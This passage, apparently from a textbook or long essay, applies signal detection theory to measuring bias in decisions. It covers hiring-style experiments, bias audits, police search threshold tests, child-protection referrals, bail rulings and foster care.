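The two rejected interventions illustrate how bias can disappear from a set of labels without the labels getting any better. Someone who applies fixed cutoffs for science grades and interviews has little room to favour attractive applicants, even if the cutoffs are poor. A rule can therefore reduce the gap in c simply because people follow it, but d' improves only if the rule picks out the right applicants.

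People who compared applicants with the average treated attractive and unattractive applicants equally, with c close to 0.4 for both groups. But they accepted only 39% of applicants, although the instructions asked for about half, and rejected many strong applicants from both groups.

In a third round, 2,006 Democrats and Republicans saw a photograph and a party logo on every application. Without any intervention, average c was -0.18 for their own party and 0.18 for the other party, while the gap for attractiveness was only 0.08. The rule requiring two of three standards reduced both biases, though some political favouritism remained. Practice with feedback again improved sensitivity slightly but left both biases in place. A fourth round tested people who reported hiring experience. Roy and colleagues report that the four successful interventions kept their effects across the last two rounds,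 which makes it less likely that the results depend on participants' inexperience.

### The experimenter's standard of merit

Roy and colleagues' task has an exact scoring rule, based on the sum of four numbers, and the winning interventions gave participants a workable approximation to it. Employers have no such rule and must learn from later performance which facts about applicants matter. A confident but mistaken rule could have the same effect as the science and interview cutoffs had in the contest.

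The scoring rule also counts some reasonable disagreements as errors. A participant who thinks excellent letters matter more than a polished interview might accept an applicant who scores 13 and reject one who scores 14. In the task this counts as low sensitivity because the instructions give the four facts equal weight, but it might be sound judgement in a real admissions office.

Because strong applicants are equally common in each group, using attractiveness or party can't improve anyone's decisions in the honour society task, so any use of them is a mistake. This makes the results easy to interpret, but the experiments cannot show what people would do in the hardest cases, where one group really contains more strong applicants and equal criteria no longer give equal implied thresholds. Participants are also told to accept about half of the applicants, so someone who accepts a larger share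 of the attractive applicants has to reject a larger share of the others. The results therefore can't show whether people favour attractive applicants or penalise unattractive ones.

Invented applicants may also bring out different behaviour from real ones. *Reducing Discrimination* describes field studies in which car dealers gave white customers bigger discounts than Black customers. But its reference list includes a 2016 paper by Axt, Ebersole and Nosek whose title refers to a "pro-Black bias in social judgment", and another experiment with the Judgment Bias Task found a bias in favour of women. Perhaps people on a website about prejudice take more care not to seem racist or sexist than a dealer trying to make a sale. Whatever the reason, the direction of a bias in this task is poor evidence of its direction in any particular firm. The experiments are more useful for learning which changes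 affect c and which affect d'.

### Judging other people's decisions

In the experiments so far, participants made the decisions themselves. Auditors instead judge whether somebody else's decision seems biased. That judgment is also a label, with its own sensitivity and threshold.

Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, in *On Bias in Detecting Bias* (2026), measured both with a method they call the Bias Detection Task. Participants read about a company where a panel of supervisors decides who gets a pay rise. Each employee has three performance scores and deserves a rise if their average is above 3.5. Participants aren't told this rule, but learn it by predicting the panel's decisions and seeing the results, until they get 18 of 20 consecutive cases right. The cases in this phase have no names or faces, and the panel always follows the rule.

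Participants then hear that there have been complaints of bias. They review 256 close calls, each with a name, a portrait, the three scores and the panel's decision, and flag the decisions that look biased. A case is truly positive if the panel broke the rule, by refusing a deserved rise or granting an undeserved one. A low c therefore means the reviewer flags decisions readily.

About 1,700 people, roughly half of them women, took part in five studies. In the first, the panel was biased against women, refusing a rise to half the women who deserved one and granting one to half the men who did not. Reviewers were fairly good at spotting broken rules (d' = 1.66) and slightly reluctant to flag them (c = 0.15).

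They were much more willing to flag a refusal than a grant, with a difference in c of 0.52. They were also somewhat more willing, by about 0.10, to flag cases that fit the usual picture of discrimination, in which a woman was refused a rise or a man was given one. This second effect may have been sensible learning, since the panel broke the rule only in such cases. The panel refused 96 women, 32 of whom deserved a rise, and 32 men, none of whom did.

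The second study repeated the first and added a panel biased against men. With this panel, gender had almost no effect on how readily reviewers flagged a decision. If they had relied only on what they learned about the panel, they should have been readier to flag a man refused a rise or a woman given one. Their ratings afterwards showed that they had noticed the panel favoured women, but this only cancelled out their earlier expectations.

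The third study is the most useful for an auditor, because the panel treated men and women identically. It broke the rule in 24 of the 64 cases of each kind: women refused, women granted, men refused and men granted. Because these rates were equal, learning them could not justify any difference in c. Reviewers still flagged the stereotypical cases more readily, but the difference in c was only 0.035, compared with 0.41 between refusals and grants. At the average d' of 1.74, the larger difference corresponds to flagging a refusal when it had about a 36% chance of breaking the rule, and a grant only when the chance was about 53%.

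Sensitivity (d') changed much less. Reviewers were slightly better at judging refusals than grants, by 0.07 in d'. The employee's gender had no detectable effect on d', either alone or in combination with the decision. Stereotypes about who suffers discrimination seem to affect how much evidence reviewers demand, but there is no sign that they make reviewers examine stereotypical cases more carefully.

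The last two studies were designed to find the source of these effects. In one, the panel assigned trainees to two departments with equal pay and prestige, so neither decision was more harmful. The difference between the two kinds of decision vanished, and the effect of gender was no longer significant. In the other, participants saw no panel decisions and chose for themselves who should get a rise. Jakob and colleagues then compared these choices with those a biased panel would have made.

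People who made their own choices leaned towards granting pay rises. This leaning alone would make reviewers disagree with refusals more often than with grants, and it was large enough to explain the whole difference in the comparable reviewing condition. But the people making their own choices did not favour women or men, so the effect of gender seems to arise when reviewers ask why a panel made its decision, after they have worked out what the employee deserved. This reasoning assumes that people judge merit the same way whether or not they can see somebody else's decision, and Jakob and colleagues acknowledge that this might not be true.

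Men had a higher d' than women in every study, by 0.14 to 0.32 where an estimate is reported, and the reason is unknown. Women might be expected to do better if they have more experience of sexism. The difference persisted when the panel was biased against men, when the task concerned departments and when there was no panel, so it probably has little to do with discrimination. Jakob and colleagues suspect that the men and women who finished the experiment differed in other ways, since 40% of the women and 24% of the men dropped out of the first study. The result is not a good reason to choose auditors by sex.

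The main results do not seem to depend on the equal-variance model, because they held when the researchers repeated the analysis with three other shapes for the evidence distributions. But the participants were all white and under 50, and they judged white employees in one imaginary company. Auditors of decisions about race, or professionals who review such cases every day, could behave differently.

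Counting flags can mislead someone auditing labels. Suppose a recruiter wrongly rejects some applicants from one group and wrongly accepts an equal number from another. Auditors like these would flag more of the wrongful rejections, so the firm would hear much less about the wrongful acceptances. The count would reflect the auditors' thresholds as well as the recruiter's.

This is another reason to have auditors decide each case before they see the recruiter's label, and to have the analyst compare the two. In the last study, people who worked this way showed no significant difference between men and women. Their generosity would still make the reference labels too lenient, but the firm could measure this by including some cases with known answers and calculating the auditors' own c. Training that improves their d' would help more, because moving an auditor's threshold only reduces missed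 bias by increasing false accusations, or the reverse.

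## Police records, where outcomes are known only for people searched

A police force learns whether a driver was carrying anything illegal only if an officer searches the driver, so it doesn't know the truth about most of the people its officers stop. Police search records therefore have selective outcomes, meaning that the decision being tested determines whether anyone learns the truth. An employer testing its auditors can avoid this problem by using cases with known answers.

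*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) examines 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina. Out of every 1,000 white drivers they stopped, officers searched 31 and found contraband, such as drugs or weapons, on about 10. The other 21 or so searches were false alarms. Some of the 969 unsearched drivers were presumably carrying contraband, but nobody knows how many. Without that number, we cannot calculate the hit rate, which is the share of drivers with contraband who were searched, or the false-alarm rate, which is the share of drivers without contraband who were searched.

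Searching a random sample of drivers would fill the gap, but officers generally need a legal ground for a search, such as probable cause or the driver's consent. Researchers have to make do with two other rates. The search rate is the share of stopped people whom officers search, and the find rate is the share of searches that turn something up. (Police researchers call the find rate the "hit rate", which has a different meaning in signal detection theory.) With prevalence p, hit rate H and false-alarm rate F,

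search rate = pH + (1 - p)F

find rate = pH / search rate

### Comparing search rates and find rates

The simplest check, the benchmark test, compares how often officers search each group. In North Carolina, officers searched 5.4% of the Black drivers they stopped and 3.1% of the white drivers. But like any gap in raw selection rates, this one could come from a difference in prevalence, and researchers can't adjust for things officers see but don't record, such as how nervous a driver seems.

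Gary Becker proposed the outcome test to avoid this problem. It compares find rates, so the analyst doesn't need to know what the officers saw. If officers require less evidence before searching Black drivers, a larger share of those searches should turn up nothing. In North Carolina the find rate was 29% for Black drivers and 32% for white drivers, which again suggests bias against Black drivers.

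However, the outcome test can find bias where there is none. Suppose there are two easily distinguishable kinds of white pedestrian, one with a 1% chance of carrying a weapon and the other with a 75% chance. Black pedestrians have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone with at least a 10% chance. They find weapons on 75% of the white people they search and 50% of the Black people, so they fail the outcome test despite using the same threshold for everyone.

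This problem is called infra-marginality. The threshold concerns the marginal case, the least suspicious person an officer would still search, while the find rate is an average over everyone searched. If a group has many obvious offenders, its find rate will be high even if officers also search its members on slight evidence. Some economists have defended the outcome test by arguing that drivers change their behavior in response to the police until everyone worth searching is equally likely to be an offender, which would make the find rate equal the threshold. Simoiu and colleagues cite the objection that this would require every driver to know exactly how likely a search was.

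Both tests can agree and still be wrong. Simoiu and colleagues give an invented example in which officers search 71% of "red" drivers and 64% of "blue" drivers, with find rates of 39% and 44%. Thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers would produce these rates. So would thresholds of 30% and 25%, if guilty and innocent drivers were easier to tell apart in the blue group. Such a difference could easily arise in practice, for example if innocent members of a minority expect unfair treatment and so act as nervously as guilty ones.

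### Three unknowns and two rates

In the equal-variance model, prevalence (the share of stopped drivers who were carrying contraband), d' and the threshold t together determine the search rate and the find rate. Two rates aren't enough to determine three unknowns, so for almost any assumed prevalence, some d' and t will reproduce the records exactly. The table gives such values of d' and t for the North Carolina rates, pooled across all 100 departments.

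| Assumed prevalence | d', white drivers | Implied threshold, white drivers | d', Black drivers | Implied threshold, Black drivers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 2.0 | 14% | 2.5 | 7% |
| 5% | 1.2 | 22% | 1.3 | 18% |
| 10% | 0.7 | 26% | 0.7 | 23% |

If prevalence was the same for both groups, officers had a lower threshold for Black drivers in every row. But if prevalence was 2% for white drivers and 5% for Black drivers, the thresholds were 14% for white drivers and 18% for Black drivers, so officers were harsher on white drivers. The search and find rates fit both assumptions equally well.

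### The threshold test

Simoiu and colleagues' solution, the threshold test, analyses many departments together. It assumes that an officer uses everything visible during a stop to estimate the probability that the driver is carrying contraband, and searches if this exceeds a threshold. Each racial group in each department has its own threshold and its own distribution of risk.

The original version described risk with beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. In the faster version, Pierson and colleagues derived the risks from the equal-variance model of signal detection theory, so the threshold they estimate is the implied threshold. This cut the computing time for one analysis from nearly two hours to under a minute.

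With D departments and R racial groups, there are 3DR unknowns (a prevalence, a measure of spread or d', and a threshold for each group in each department) and only 2DR observed rates. For 100 departments and four groups, there are 1,200 unknowns and 800 rates. Simoiu and colleagues reduce the number of unknowns by treating each prevalence, on a log-odds scale, as the sum of one number for the group and one for the department. They do the same for the spread on a log scale. This leaves 2(D + R - 1) + DR unknowns, or 606 in this example.

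This assumes that racial differences in risk follow the same pattern everywhere. If a Black driver's odds of carrying contraband are 1.5 times a white driver's in one city, they must be 1.5 times in every other city. Thresholds can still vary freely, so departments that search readily and departments that search rarely provide data on different parts of the same underlying distributions. With only two racial groups, there would still be two more unknowns than rates, however many departments were included. The model therefore also relies on priors, assumptions made before seeing the data about which values are plausible.

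The North Carolina results were as follows, with thresholds averaged across departments.

| Drivers | Search rate | Find rate | Estimated threshold | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% | 14–16% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% | 3–10% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% | 5–8% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% | 11–16% |

In nearly every department, the estimated thresholds were lower for Black and Hispanic drivers than for white drivers. The order held when Simoiu and colleagues split the stops by year, time of day, age or gender. As a placebo test, they replaced race with the day of the week or the season and found only small differences in thresholds, as they should have. The model reproduced the search rates almost perfectly, but this is unsurprising because every group in every department had its own threshold. Its typical error of 2.9 percentage points for find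 rates is a better measure of the fit.

Some searches, such as those that follow an arrest, require less evidence by law or policy, so Simoiu and colleagues repeated the analysis with only probable-cause searches, excluding those that might have depended on a driver's probation status. The thresholds became 40% for white drivers, 38% for Asian drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers and 8% for Black drivers. The order of the thresholds therefore seems more trustworthy than their exact levels. The records didn't include what officers suspected, so a lower threshold for more serious contraband could still explain part of the gap.

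In Raleigh, the threshold test and the outcome test disagreed. Officers there searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband in 16% of searches of Black drivers and 13% of searches of white drivers. By the outcome test, officers were biased against white drivers. But the threshold test estimated a lower search threshold for Black drivers (6%) than for white drivers (9%), which suggests bias against Black drivers. Simoiu and colleagues trust the threshold test here, partly because bias against white drivers would contradict earlier research, which is a weak reason to prefer a new test. A better reason is that searches prompted by seeing suspected contraband were three times as common in stops of Black drivers, and 52% of such searches succeed. These searches could raise the overall find rate for Black drivers and hide other searches made on weaker evidence.

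The conclusion still depends on the model. If d' were about 1.5 for both groups, Raleigh's rates would imply thresholds of about 7% for white drivers and 8% for Black drivers. Comparing only the searches that did not begin with visible contraband would be a more direct check.

### New York and the national data

Pierson and colleagues applied the faster test to 2.7 million pedestrian stops in New York City between 2008 and 2012, made under the "stop-and-frisk" practice that a federal court later ruled discriminatory. Officers could frisk the people they stopped, patting them down for weapons. Within precincts, officers consistently applied a lower threshold for frisking Black and Hispanic pedestrians than for frisking white pedestrians.

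They also studied the decision to stop someone, which is harder because the records leave out people whom officers chose not to stop. They used about 723,000 stops in which officers suspected a weapon. They assumed that officers were equally likely to encounter anyone living in the precinct, so they used census figures for the racial mix of the people officers could have stopped. The estimated thresholds for a stop were about 6% for white, 2% for Hispanic and 1% for Black pedestrians. In terms of the ratio k, officers acted as if missing a weapon was about 16 times as bad as a fruitless stop for white pedestrians, and 99 times as bad for Black pedestrians.

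The census is a poor guide to who is on the street in places like a business district at noon. Pierson and colleagues therefore varied the assumed white share of the people officers encountered, from half the census figure to double. The thresholds hardly changed, staying between 5.7% and 6.1% for white pedestrians, 1.8% and 2.1% for Hispanic pedestrians, and 0.8% and 1.2% for Black pedestrians. One reason is that the find rate, which was much higher for white pedestrians, doesn't depend on the census.

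The gap in frisk thresholds also remained when Pierson and colleagues simulated officers whose thresholds varied randomly from stop to stop. They added the same amount of variation for every race, however, so the simulation doesn't rule out a false gap caused by officers being more erratic about one group. Placebo tests with the day of the week and the month worked well for frisks. They could not run these tests for stops, because the stop model needs real differences between the groups to produce an estimate.

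Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017) collected records of more than 60 million stops by state patrols across the country for *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops*. Nine states had the data for a threshold test. Searches found contraband 28% of the time for both white and Black drivers, and 22% of the time for Hispanic drivers. The estimated search thresholds were 20% for white drivers, 16% for Black drivers and 14% for Hispanic drivers. The team's 2020 update, with nearly 100 million stops, gave similar figures for state patrols. In six city forces, the estimated thresholds were 10% for white drivers and 5% for both Black and Hispanic drivers. White and Black drivers had the same find rate in the 2017 data, so the finding of bias against Black drivers depended on the model's estimate that a small number of them were very likely to be carrying contraband.

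### How much the model decides

Goel, who helped create the threshold test, has since criticised it. Gaebler and Goel (2025) argue in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* that the test's estimates are sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone do not determine them. Better evidence is available in some courts, where cases reach judges more or less at random, but rarely for police searches.

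Yuan and Ye (2026), in *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, found a sign of this problem in the New York data. They built on the veil-of-darkness test, which compares stops made at the same time of day in different seasons, so that some happen in daylight and others in darkness. Officers can see a person's race less easily in the dark, but the risk that people on the street are carrying weapons should be about the same. Yuan and Ye selected 146,491 of the weapon-related stops and ran the threshold test separately on those made in daylight and those made in darkness. The estimated distributions of risk differed greatly between the two groups.

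People out at 7 p.m. in June may differ from those out at 7 p.m. in December, which could explain some of the change. But Yuan and Ye saw the same instability in simulated data, where they made the risks identical by day and night. Their simulation used a simplified version of the test, so it may exaggerate the problem.

Their remedy forces the distributions to be the same in light and darkness and requires each group's threshold to be no higher in darkness. In the simulation, this version detected more of the biased precincts but estimated the thresholds less accurately. It had an advantage because the simulated thresholds satisfied the rule it imposed.

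The rule is hard to justify. Yuan and Ye argue that lowering every group's threshold brings the thresholds closer together, as should happen when officers cannot see race. But if daylight thresholds of 6% and 5% fell to 5% and 1% in darkness, the gap would grow from one percentage point to four. The other half of the proposal, requiring the same distribution of risk, seems more useful. In New York, the new version and the original both showed that officers favoured white pedestrians.

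### When search rates and find rates agree

Gaebler and Goel's alternative, the robust outcome test, needs no estimates of d' or prevalence. It finds bias against a group only if officers search its members more often and those searches succeed less often. If only one of these is true, the result is inconclusive.

Simoiu and colleagues' example of red and blue drivers shows that this combination can mislead, so the test needs a condition. As the risk of carrying contraband increases, the Black share of stopped people at each level of risk must either never fall or never rise. Statisticians call this the monotone likelihood ratio property. It ensures that, whatever common threshold is used, the same group has a larger share of its members above it, and those members are riskier on average than their counterparts in the other group.

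The proof works by supposing that officers do not have a lower threshold for Black drivers. There are two possibilities:

- If Black drivers are the lower-risk group, no more of them than of white drivers would exceed a common threshold, and a higher threshold for them would only reduce the number. Officers therefore don't search them more often.
- If Black drivers are the higher-risk group, those above a common threshold are at least as risky on average as the white drivers above it, and a higher threshold would only make them riskier. Searches of them therefore don't succeed less often.

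Either way, one of the two signs of bias is missing, so if both are present, the threshold for Black drivers must be lower. Gaebler and Goel also prove a more general version, in which officers have no sharp threshold but become more likely to search as risk rises. This version requires that officers respond to risk in a similar way for both groups.

In the equal-variance model, the condition holds exactly when d' is the same for both groups, whatever their prevalence. The logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' risk distributions is then a straight line plotted against the log-odds of risk. If d' differs, the curve is a parabola, which both rises and falls.

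A fairly small difference in d' can make the robust test find bias where there is none. In North Carolina as a whole, officers searched Black drivers more often and found contraband less often, so by the robust test they were biased against Black drivers. But if prevalence was 2% for white drivers and 3.3% for Black drivers, the same rates would imply a d' of 2.0 for white drivers and 1.7 for Black drivers, and a threshold of 14% for both. With a larger difference in d', as in the earlier example with prevalences of 2% and 5%, the robust test would be wrong about which group officers treated more harshly.

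Gaebler and Goel expect the condition to hold when the two groups are similarly difficult to judge. If it fails, they suggest, one might wonder whether decision-makers are ignoring useful information to hide discrimination. Simoiu and colleagues had raised a more benign possibility, that innocent Black drivers are nervous because they expect unfair treatment. Officers would then have a lower d' for Black drivers, which would make the robust test find too much bias against those drivers.

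### Checking the condition

Gaebler and Goel checked the condition in four settings by estimating each person's risk from recorded information:

- the risk of default among applicants to an online lender
- the risk of reoffending among defendants in Broward County, Florida, using COMPAS scores
- the risk that a pedestrian stopped in New York was carrying a weapon
- the chance that a law student would pass the bar exam

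They then looked at how the Black or Hispanic share changed as the estimated risk or chance increased. The share rose or fell steadily, with some exceptions.

These checks are encouraging but indirect. Selective outcomes affect them too, since the lending model was trained only on people who had received loans and the weapons model only on people officers had frisked. More importantly, the condition concerns risk as the decision-maker could judge it. A model that uses the same recorded facts about everyone might estimate risk equally well for two groups even if officers find it much harder to judge in one of them.

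Gaebler and Goel also used the estimated risks to simulate decision-makers with every combination of thresholds for two groups. When the robust test was conclusive, it was nearly always right, even though the condition held only approximately. It was inconclusive more often when prevalence differed a lot between the groups. The ordinary outcome test often found discrimination against the group that the simulated decision-makers had favoured.

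Gaebler and Goel then applied it to 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian police agencies in 2022. In the 2024 preprint of the paper, they report evidence of discrimination against Black people in 33 of the agencies and against Hispanic people in 32. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive. By the ordinary outcome test, about a third of the agencies had searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people, which they consider implausible given earlier research.

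The robust test is more conservative than the threshold test. In North Carolina, Simoiu and colleagues reported that search rates and find rates both suggested bias against Black drivers in 57 of the 100 departments and bias against white drivers in one, while the two rates conflicted in the other 42. The threshold test had found lower thresholds for Black drivers in nearly all the departments. The robust test is inconclusive for Raleigh.

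Because the test is cautious, an inconclusive result may mean either that officers are fair or that the test has missed their bias. A positive result does not show how large the bias is, or whether officers apply a lower standard to Black drivers or have a distorted view of them. The test also assumes that officers accurately record what they find.

### Who ends up in the records

Tests of search decisions cover only people whom officers have stopped, and the stops may themselves be biased. Suppose officers stop 1,000 Black drivers and search 54 of them. Had the drivers been white, officers would have stopped only 600 of them, including all 54 who were searched. The search rate is 5.4% in the records but 9% among those 600. Unjustified stops therefore make the searches look fairer on the benchmark test, and could turn a positive result on the robust test into an inconclusive one.

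*Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (2026) deals with the same problem in data on police use of force. It jointly varies its assumptions about how much discrimination there was in stops and how far unrecorded differences between people could have distorted the comparison. If there was no discrimination in stops, the racial disparity in force is no longer statistically significant once the measure of unrecorded differences reaches 1.06, where 1 means no distortion. The disparity can remain significant until the measure reaches 1.33 if there was discrimination in stops.

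Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, prove that if officers are biased against Black people, a model trained on the results of their searches can end up favouring Black people. Suppose that half the people of each race have a 5% chance of carrying contraband and half have a 25% chance, and that officers can tell who is in which risk group from behaviour that the records omit. Officers search white people whose chance is above 10% and Black people whose chance is above 3%. They therefore search only the riskier white people, and find contraband on 25% of them, but they search every Black person, and find it on 15%. A model trained on these searches will predict a risk of 25% for white people and 15% for Black people, although the true average is 15% for both.

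The reversal depends on how the data scientist uses the records. A model that treats everyone unsearched as innocent predicts a risk of 12.5% for white people and 15% for Black people. A model that predicts whom officers will search gives a search probability of 50% for white people and 100% for Black people, reproducing the officers' bias in full.

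## Records from child protection, courts, hiring and admissions

Child-protection agencies, like the police, learn the truth about only some people, because they investigate only the children reported to them. Researchers have filled this kind of gap by taking the number of missed cases from a separate survey or by comparing decision-makers who received similar cases by chance.

### Maltreated children whom nobody reported

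Mumpower and McClelland (2014), in *A signal detection theory analysis of racial and ethnic disproportionality*, used a survey and treated California's whole child welfare system as one labeller. A "yes" is a referral of a child to the agency by someone such as a teacher, police officer or neighbour. The agency then investigates and "substantiates" the referral if it concludes that abuse or neglect took place. Mumpower and McClelland counted substantiated referrals as hits and all others as false alarms.

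The estimate of misses relied on a federal study from 2005 and 2006 that asked professionals in schools, hospitals, police departments and other services about maltreated children they had come across, including those unknown to child protection agencies. The study estimated that 28.6 of every 1,000 white children nationally were maltreated. In 2010 California substantiated referrals for 7.4 of every 1,000 white children, so by this reckoning it missed the other 21.2.

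The federal study used two definitions of maltreatment. The harm standard counts only children who have suffered demonstrable harm, while the endangerment standard also counts children whom abuse or neglect has put in danger. The last column below applies the implied-threshold formula to Mumpower and McClelland's rates.

| Standard | Children | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c | Implied threshold |
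| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Endangerment | Black | 46% | 10% | 1.18 | 0.70 | 11% |
| Endangerment | Hispanic | 32% | 4% | 1.29 | 1.12 | 12% |
| Endangerment | White | 26% | 3% | 1.19 | 1.24 | 11% |
| Harm | Black | 94% | 10% | 2.87 | -0.13 | 2% |
| Harm | Hispanic | 68% | 4% | 2.22 | 0.66 | 6% |
| Harm | White | 59% | 3% | 2.06 | 0.81 | 6% |

By either standard, c is much lower for Black children, and Mumpower and McClelland conclude that the main difference between the groups is a lower threshold for referring Black children. They calculate that, under the endangerment standard, applying the criterion for white children to Black children would cut referrals from 117 to 45 per 1,000 and false alarms from 94 to 32, but raise misses from 27 to 37.

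Under the endangerment standard, however, the implied thresholds are almost the same for all three groups. The federal study found that 5.0% of Black children were maltreated, compared with 2.9% of white children, a difference that Mumpower and McClelland say largely disappears after accounting for poverty and other risks. Because of this difference, the same evidence implies a higher risk for a Black child than for a white child. Someone who referred every child with at least an 11% chance of being maltreated would need a c of about 0.77 for Black children, close to the actual 0.70.

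Mumpower and McClelland missed this partly because of what looks like an arithmetic error. They report that the system acted as if one miss were as bad as 8.4 false alarms for Black children, 7.3 for Hispanic children and 6.4 for white children, and say it is hard to think of a reason for such differences. But their formula gives 7.6 for Hispanic children and 7.8 for white children, which removes most of the difference. Under the harm standard there is a real difference, with one miss treated as being as bad as about 60 false alarms for Black children and 15 for white children.

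That result depends on a small number of misses. The federal study estimated that 24.0 of every 1,000 Black children had suffered harm, and California had substantiated referrals for 22.6, leaving 1.4 misses per 1,000. If the true figure in California were 10% higher than the national estimate, d' for Black children would fall from 2.87 to 2.36, c would rise from -0.13 to 0.12, and the implied threshold would double to 3.5%. Mumpower and McClelland acknowledge that an error of this size could remove the group differences in d'. The federal study was a national survey from several years earlier, so its estimate could easily be off by 10% for one state.

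The assumption that every unsubstantiated referral is a false alarm matters just as much. An investigator may fail to find evidence of maltreatment that did occur, and the researchers cite studies in which children with substantiated and unsubstantiated referrals had similar needs. If one in five unsubstantiated referrals concerned a maltreated child, the implied thresholds under the endangerment standard would be 8% for Black children and 16% for white children. The records clearly show more referrals of Black children, but whether people required less evidence to refer them depends on assumptions that nobody has checked.

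### Lenient and strict judges

When cases are randomly assigned to decision-makers, researchers can estimate the missing outcomes without a survey. In a bail hearing, a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. The judge is supposed to detain people who would otherwise commit "misconduct", which usually means missing a court date or being arrested again. The records show whether released defendants committed misconduct, but not whether detained defendants would have.

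Suppose a court assigns defendants to judges at random, and one judge releases 95% of them. If 32% of those released commit misconduct, then between 30% and 35% of all that judge's defendants would have done so if released, depending on the other 5%. Since stricter judges see similar defendants, the same range applies to their defendants. If no judge is that lenient, researchers can plot the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released against the judge's release rate, and extend the trend to a release rate of 100%.

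Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, applied this method to New York City. They started with 1.46 million arraignments between 2008 and 2013. After they removed cases that ended at the hearing, cases heading for dismissal, and some others, 595,186 cases and 268 judges remained. Judges work on a rotating schedule, so defendants who appear in the same court at about the same time are assigned to judges almost at random. As expected, defendants' recorded characteristics did not significantly predict how lenient their judge was.

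Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. Among those released, 26.6% of white defendants and 33.2% of Black defendants committed misconduct. Extending the trend gave an estimated misconduct risk of 34.6% for all white defendants and 43.6% for all Black defendants.

These three numbers are enough to calculate the error rates. Let R be the release rate, m the misconduct rate among released defendants, and p the estimated risk for all defendants, which is the prevalence. If "yes" means detaining someone,

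hit rate = 1 - Rm/p

false-alarm rate = 1 - R(1 - m)/(1 - p)

Of every 100 white defendants, 34.6 would commit misconduct if released. Judges released 20.4 of them (Rm is 20.4%) and detained the rest, a hit rate of 41%. The false-alarm rate is 14%. For Black defendants, the hit rate is 47% and the false-alarm rate is 18%. Judges were therefore more likely to detain Black defendants than white defendants, whether or not they would have committed misconduct.

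Arnold and colleagues average the two gaps into a single measure of how differently judges treat white and Black defendants who would behave the same way. After adjustment for court and time, the release rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for white defendants, and 4.2 points of this gap remained among defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Other ways of extending the trend gave 5.4 points. Closing the 4.2-point gap would mean releasing about 2,600 more Black defendants a year. About 87% of the judges showed some disparity against Black defendants.

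The finding does not depend much on the extrapolation. If the risk for white defendants is 34.6%, the risk for Black defendants would have to be 51.6% for the disparity to vanish. If police rearrest Black defendants more readily, the method overstates their risk and so understates the disparity. The results were also similar when misconduct meant only missing a court date. Imprecision is a better reason for caution than biased policing. When Arnold and colleagues let judges' leniency change over time in more flexible ways, the estimates stayed about the same size but became too imprecise to rule out zero disparity.

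### The same records, different thresholds

The 4.2-point disparity is a difference in error rates. Judges who held everyone to the same implied threshold could still produce such a difference if risk differed between the groups. To estimate the thresholds, Arnold and colleagues added a model in which each judge sees evidence with normally distributed noise and detains defendants whose estimated risk exceeds the judge's threshold. This is the equal-variance model, except that d' is called "signal quality".

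They estimate that, on average, judges detained white defendants whose risk was above 65% and Black defendants whose risk was above 58%. The difference of 7.4 percentage points has a standard error of 3.8, so the true difference could be close to zero. Judges also had better evidence about white defendants, with an average d' of 1.39, compared with 0.97 for Black defendants.

The thresholds change much more than the disparity when the estimated risk changes. The table shows both under three estimates of the risk. The disparities are Arnold and colleagues' own. The thresholds come from applying the equal-variance model to the release and misconduct rates of all the judges together, so they are rougher than those from the full model.

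| How risk was estimated | Risk, white | Risk, Black | Disparity | Threshold, white | Threshold, Black |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 5.4 points | 46% | 46% |
| Flexible curve | 34.6% | 43.6% | 4.2 points | 48% | 54% |
| Model of judges' decisions | 39.1% | 44.1% | 4.7 points | 64% | 55% |

Every row has a disparity of about five points against Black defendants. But judges appear to use the same threshold for both groups in the first row, a more lenient one for Black defendants in the second, and a harsher one in the third. The last two rows differ mainly because the estimated risk for white defendants is 4.5 points higher in the third. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that judges detained Black defendants more often than equally risky white ones, but only weak evidence that they applied a lower threshold to Black defendants.

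The model also implies that the disparity would reverse if judges became more lenient with Black defendants until the thresholds matched. White defendants would then be 4.2 percentage points less likely to be released than equally risky Black defendants. Judges have weaker evidence about Black defendants, so their estimates of these defendants' risk stay closer to the average of 44%, and few would reach a detention threshold of 65%.

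### Foster care, where few outcomes are missing

Extrapolation is safer when most outcomes are on record. Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*, studied child protection in Michigan, where investigators place only 3.4% of the children they investigate in foster care. The other 96.6% stay at home, and the researchers measured maltreatment among them by whether records show that the agency investigated them again within six months.

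Hotline screeners decide which calls to investigate, and investigators then decide whether to remove the child. Cases reach the staff at both stages roughly at random. Among children with the same potential for maltreatment at home, screeners passed on calls about Black children 5 percentage points more often, and investigators placed Black children in care 1.7 points more often. Even without extrapolation, the gap in investigators' placements must lie between about 1.2 and 2.1 points, assuming investigators affect later maltreatment only by removing children. Screeners accounted for 13% to 19% of the total disparity in placements, a share that a study of investigators alone would have missed.

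The racial gap in removals was much larger among children who would have been maltreated at home. Investigators removed 13.4% of the Black children and 7.6% of the white children in this group, compared with 2.9% of the Black children and 2.1% of the white children who would have been safe at home. Earlier research in Michigan found that foster care improved the prospects of children in borderline cases, so Baron and colleagues suggest that the system may be failing white children by leaving them in danger. Someone who assumed that removal always harms a family would interpret the same figures as harshness towards Black families.

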